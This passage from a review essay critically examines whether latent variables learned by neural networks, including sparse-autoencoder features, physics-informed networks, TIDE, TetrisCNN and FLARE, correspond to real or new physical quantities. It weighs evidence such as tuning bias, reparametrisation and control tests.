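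In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) applied the method to physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature, and its training penalises it for violating a known equation. The researchers split the last 128 internal numbers into 512 features and compared each feature with fields such as the size of the solution, its slope or the location of a shock. The best correlation was 0.951.

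They calculated these fields from separate reference solutions, because the network's output is a linear function of the same 128 numbers and would correlate with them trivially. This helps less than it seems to, because if the network has solved its equation well, its output is almost equal to the reference solution. In another control, the correlations far exceeded those for randomly shuffled fields. But shuffling destroys the smoothness of physical fields, so even a smooth feature with no special meaning could pass this test. Shifting a field in space or time would be a harder test, since it would keep the field smooth.

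Patil and colleagues also removed features and found that the resulting change in the output was 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than when they removed principal components or similar directions. Some of that difference follows from sparsity, because a feature that is active at only a few places can't affect the rest. Matched random features are a fairer comparison. For fields with a clear structure, removing the physical features still produced a more concentrated change than removing the random ones, though the margin varied widely.

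This autoencoder's features are constrained to be non-negative, so a single feature can't track a quantity that changes sign, such as the displacement of a wave. Describing fields with two features instead of one raised the R² by 0.05 to 0.15, which is an artefact of this constraint. Two features may therefore represent a single physical variable.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries for language models contained features that captured information missing from smaller ones. They could also split features that looked elementary. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". A sparse autoencoder's features can therefore be useful for describing a network, but their usefulness doesn't show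 that they are the basic variables of the network or of nature.

### One representation, two outputs

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, with such doubts in mind. The IceCube detector uses light sensors deep in the Antarctic ice to record flashes caused by neutrinos. A transformer called PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and an output network uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from.

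The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per event. They chose its settings without looking at any physical labels, then searched for meaningful features in one set of events and tested them in another. They compared each candidate with controls matched for other properties of the events. They also repeated the training from different random starts and drew conclusions only from patterns that recurred across runs. The features that passed tracked the brightness of an event, the quality of its signals, the share of less reliable light pulses, and geometry.

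Removing or overwriting these features, one by one or in groups, left the estimated direction essentially unchanged. The autoencoder had kept the relevant information, since replacing the 256 numbers with its full reconstruction moved the estimate by only 0.65 degrees on average, whereas replacing them with their average over all events moved it by 56 degrees. The direction output was most sensitive to a different axis in the latent space, which was stable but had no simple physical interpretation.

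It is less surprising that brightness was readable, because PolarBERT's original training included predicting the total charge that the sensors measured, which is how the researchers define brightness. As with touch in PokeWorld, the model had stored a quantity it was trained to predict.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same frozen numbers to predict the error in the direction estimate. Interventions confirmed that this output did depend on the features for brightness and clean signals, which makes physical sense because bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct. When they kept the fifth of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error in direction was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected a fifth by the best single detector measurement.

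## Has the approach found variables that nobody had named?

Almost every quantity that researchers have matched to a latent variable already had a name, including brightness, gravitational force and the angle of a pendulum. Testing a method on familiar systems is reasonable because researchers can check the answer only on those systems. But success on a familiar system is weaker evidence than it seems that the method will work on an unfamiliar one.

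### Knowing when to stop

Researchers who already know a system's variables can adjust the method until it finds them. They choose the width of the layer, the strength of each penalty and the length of training, and they can change these settings if the result looks strange. They will tend to stop when the variable they expect, such as an angle, appears. Suppose each combination of settings has a 10% chance of producing a close match by luck. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the researchers then apply the lucky settings to a flame, whose variables are unknown, the chance of a match is still 10%, and nobody would recognise it.

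In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) are unusually open about such a choice. Their method, TIDE, penalises latent variables that change abruptly. It measures how much each variable changes from frame to frame, how much those changes themselves change, and so on up to the fourth order, weighting each order five times as heavily as the one before. They say they chose four orders and a factor of five because these values "yield meaningful state variables". They used the same values for all nine systems, which limits the tuning, but they could compare the latent variables with known quantities for only four.

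### Twenty-four variables, or eight

Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt on unfamiliar systems. They estimated how many variables a system has from the wide latent layer of one autoencoder, then trained a second autoencoder with that many latent units. Besides pendulums, they used videos of a lava lamp, a fireplace and an inflatable air dancer.

Zhang and colleagues later re-estimated the numbers with both the earlier method and TIDE. Each estimate is an average over three training runs. The 2022 figures in the table come from Columbia Engineering's announcement (2022), which gives no figure for the elastic double pendulum.

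| System | True number | First estimate, 2022 | Earlier method, rerun | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | – | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

Even the number of variables is unsettled for the flames, where the highest estimate is three times the lowest. The rerun's estimate for the elastic pendulum was 1.5 too low, so its estimate for the flames may be too low as well. TIDE found the correct number for both pendulums, which counts in its favour, but neither pendulum has more than six variables.

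When a system has many variables, their number is hard to estimate from any realistic amount of video. If each of 24 variables could only be "low" or "high", there would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, but an hour of video at 60 frames per second has only 216,000 frames. Most combinations would never appear, so a frame's nearest neighbours could be far away, and the estimator relies on them being close. The original counts are therefore a poor standard for judging later methods, although Yu and colleagues used them as one.

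Chen and colleagues used the variables to help keep long video forecasts stable and as an indicator of stability. They also tested the variables' robustness, but left interpreting them to future work.

Two follow-up studies, each including a member of the original team, have not shown that the approach has found variables nobody had named. Zhang and colleagues fitted formulas only for systems whose standard variables they knew. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, studied a mass on a spring, a single pendulum, a double pendulum and the flow behind a cylinder, but not the lava lamp, the air dancer or the flames.

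### Unfamiliar physics or torn coordinates?

The original team couldn't identify all the variables the program found, even for the double pendulum. According to Columbia Engineering's announcement, two of the four loosely followed the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but they were different ones. The announcement presents this as a sign that there are "alternative ways to describe the universe".

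Reparametrisation is a simpler explanation, since little in the training favoured one set of four variables over another.

When Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier method, its variables jumped suddenly during a video, while TIDE's changed smoothly. For the double pendulum, both sets shared about the same amount of information with the known variables, 1.35 for the earlier method and 1.39 for TIDE, but the error of the best short formula fell from 0.26 to 0.007 with TIDE. A formula built from sines, sums and products can't reproduce sudden jumps, even if the variable holds the right information. The two mysterious variables were probably hard to identify at least partly because the encoder had made the coordinates discontinuous, and not because they represented unfamiliar physics.

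One of TIDE's two variables for the single pendulum has the formula

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues believe they are the first to derive explicit formulas for state variables learned without prior knowledge of the system. Training the network didn't require such knowledge, but finding the formula did, because the search needed θ as an input. The formula expresses the latent variable in terms of a quantity that already has a name, and for a flame, nobody knows which quantities to use as inputs.

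### Latent variables with names built in

Another approach is to design the network so that each latent variable has a known meaning from the start. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) does this for data from a quantum simulator, a grid of individually held atoms that imitates a magnetic material. Measuring the grid gives a snapshot in which every atom has a spin of +1 or −1.

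Physicists describe such snapshots with *correlators*. A correlator is the product of the spins in a small pattern, averaged over all positions of that pattern on the grid. For a single atom, it is the average spin, called the magnetisation. For two neighbouring atoms, it is 1 if every neighbouring pair has equal spins and −1 if every pair has opposite spins.

Each latent variable in TetrisCNN comes from a separate branch of the network that sees only one pattern, such as a single atom, a neighbouring pair or a diagonal pair. The largest pattern in the main experiments was a square of four atoms. A branch can compute a complicated function of the spins in its pattern, but two spins S₁ and S₂ have only four possible combinations, so any function of them can be written exactly as

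c₀ + c₁S₁ + c₂S₂ + c₁₂S₁S₂.

The branch then averages this function over the grid, which gives a weighted sum of correlators. The same argument works for larger patterns. An L1 penalty, stronger for larger patterns, switches off unneeded branches.

The researchers applied TetrisCNN to two existing experiments in which the atoms gradually changed from one kind of order to another. They first used other methods to estimate when the change happened, then trained TetrisCNN to tell earlier snapshots from later ones.

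In the first experiment, with 64 atoms, only the single-atom branch remained. The network classified 99.1% of new snapshots correctly by checking whether the magnetisation was above or below 0.387. Magnetisation is a known quantity, but identifying it showed, as the accuracy alone would not have, that the labels marked the moment when the atoms lost their initial alignment, about 1.1 microseconds into the experiment. Physicists were more interested in the later appearance of an alternating pattern, which calculations for similar grids place at about 2.6 to 3.2 microseconds.

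The second experiment had 42 atoms, measured along two directions, X and Z. Three branches survived. They corresponded closely to the magnetisation M along X, the correlator N for nearest neighbours along Z, and the correlator D for diagonal neighbours along Z. The boundary between the two classes was approximately

0.68M² + 0.21M + N − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0.

This formula reproduced 99.84% of the network's decisions using only the three surviving branches, so the weakened branches can't have carried much information.

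The M² term is closely related to the established *order parameter*, the quantity physicists use to recognise this transition. The other two correlators are standard measurements that physicists don't normally use as order parameters, but they were more useful for classifying single snapshots. A network trained only on Z measurements was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for one trained only on X measurements.

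The atoms start in a checkerboard of opposite spins, for which the two Z correlators are N = −1 and D = 1. If M is zero, the left-hand side of the formula is −1.46 for this pattern. It is 0.35 once the checkerboard has disappeared and all three correlators are zero. The network therefore seems to rely mainly on how much of the starting pattern remains.

The term 0.21M is more suspicious. Reversing all the spins along X should not change the physics, but it changes the sign of this term. Cybiński and colleagues note that measurement errors gave M a small non-zero average in these data, and warn that a network could exploit such an error. This term may have arisen that way.

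They also found that many different combinations of correlators classified the snapshots almost equally well, and that the penalty selected a simple one. They conclude that the selected quantities agree with existing theoretical intuition. TetrisCNN can reveal a new use for a known correlator, as it did with N and D, but each of its latent variables has to be a combination of correlators that physicists can already write down. This restriction guarantees that the variables can be interpreted, but it also limits how new they can be.

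### When prediction has to replace the answer

*Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLARE, a method that places fewer limits on what a latent variable can be. It is designed for systems that respond to an outside influence, such as a building in an earthquake. An encoder computes the latent variables from recent measurements of the response. A short equation then describes how those variables change, and the outside influence enters only through this equation. A decoder turns the result into predicted measurements.

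The researchers first tested FLARE on three simulated systems with known equations, each observed only through 64 measurements. For a driven, damped pendulum, it found the correct equation directly, with almost exactly the right coefficients. For an oscillator with two variables and a rotating body with three, the equations matched term by term only after the researchers applied an affine map to the latent variables. This affine grade of agreement is a good result for variables that the network never received, but checking it required the true variables.

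For more complicated systems, Zhu and colleagues had no short equation to compare with, so they judged FLARE mainly by its predictions. They simulated a robot arm, a metal plate with two heaters, and a two-storey frame shaken by an earthquake. FLARE predicted the next 500 steps from a short history of measurements, under kinds of arm movement, heating or shaking that were absent from its training. The table compares its average error with that of the best of nine other methods.

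| System | Measurements | FLARE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated plate | 100 temperatures | 3.20% | 4.48% |
| Robot arm | 105 marker coordinates | 1.56% | 1.84% |
| Two-storey frame | 36 displacements | 14.14% | 15.00% |

FLARE was the most accurate each time, and several other methods failed completely on the frame. But the second most accurate method on the frame, with an error less than one percentage point higher, was a GRU, a general-purpose network for sequences that contains no short equation. When the heaters behaved as they had in training, a purely linear method predicted the plate better than FLARE, with an error of 3.01% against 4.38%. Accurate forecasts therefore support using FLARE as a predictor but are weak evidence that its latent variables are physical quantities.

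The robot arm allows a stronger test. Its data come from a simulator, where the angle of every joint is known, so the researchers could check whether the latent variables match those angles even without a short equation for the arm.

### Does a useful variable need a name?

None of these studies reports a latent variable that led to a new quantity or law that other researchers then confirmed. Cybiński and colleagues say that machine learning has uncovered few unexpected phases of matter. They name two notable examples, but neither is a clear case of a constrained latent space supplying a new physical variable. One used an autoencoder to detect anomalies. Anomaly detection usually looks for data that a network reconstructs badly, so it can point to a new phase without any latent variable describing it. The other used support vector machines, an older technique for classifying data, and needed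 people to prepare the candidate correlators by hand.

A sceptic can argue that the approach only rediscovers what its designers already know. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the 2022 video study, Kramer points out that the learned variables have no units and may not be physical variables. An expert still has to interpret them.

A variable can be useful without a name. For example, a few unnamed numbers may be enough for an engineer to forecast reliably how far a building will sway. Huang and colleagues show that such numbers can also be used to answer scientific questions. They trained one network to produce smooth latent variables V from video and another to learn a function F that gives the rates of change of V. Solving F(V) = 0 gave them the states in which nothing moves, and the decoder could draw those states. They estimated a natural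 frequency from the behaviour of F near such a state, and detected chaos in the double pendulum by following two almost identical starting states.

Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect these results, so someone could check the frequency with a stopwatch without knowing what V means. Huang and colleagues still describe such analyses as a starting point that needs further verification. All four of their systems were already well understood, so the same analysis of a lava lamp or an air dancer would be more informative.

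Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory behind the 2022 study, argues in the Columbia Engineering announcement that Newton could find his law of motion only after others had defined velocity and acceleration. This argument supports the usefulness of latent variables better than it supports the claim that they are discoveries. Anyone with a ruler and a clock can measure velocity. A latent variable lacks a measurement procedure more than it lacks a name, because it exists only as the output of one trained network, and a second laboratory can't measure it without that network.

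A blind trial would help to show how much of the past success came from researchers already knowing the answer. One group could film systems and keep their variables secret, while another fixes all its settings in advance and submits its latent variables for comparison. If matches were much rarer than in published studies, that would be strong evidence that the earlier results depended on knowing the answer.

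For a system like the air dancer, evidence of discovery would have to come from two tests. First, two laboratories with different cameras and networks should find the same number of variables, and each laboratory's variables should be smooth functions of the other's. Second, changing the fan speed should alter the motion as the learned variables predict. If someone could also measure one of those variables directly, for instance with pressure sensors inside the tube, other researchers could test it without the network.
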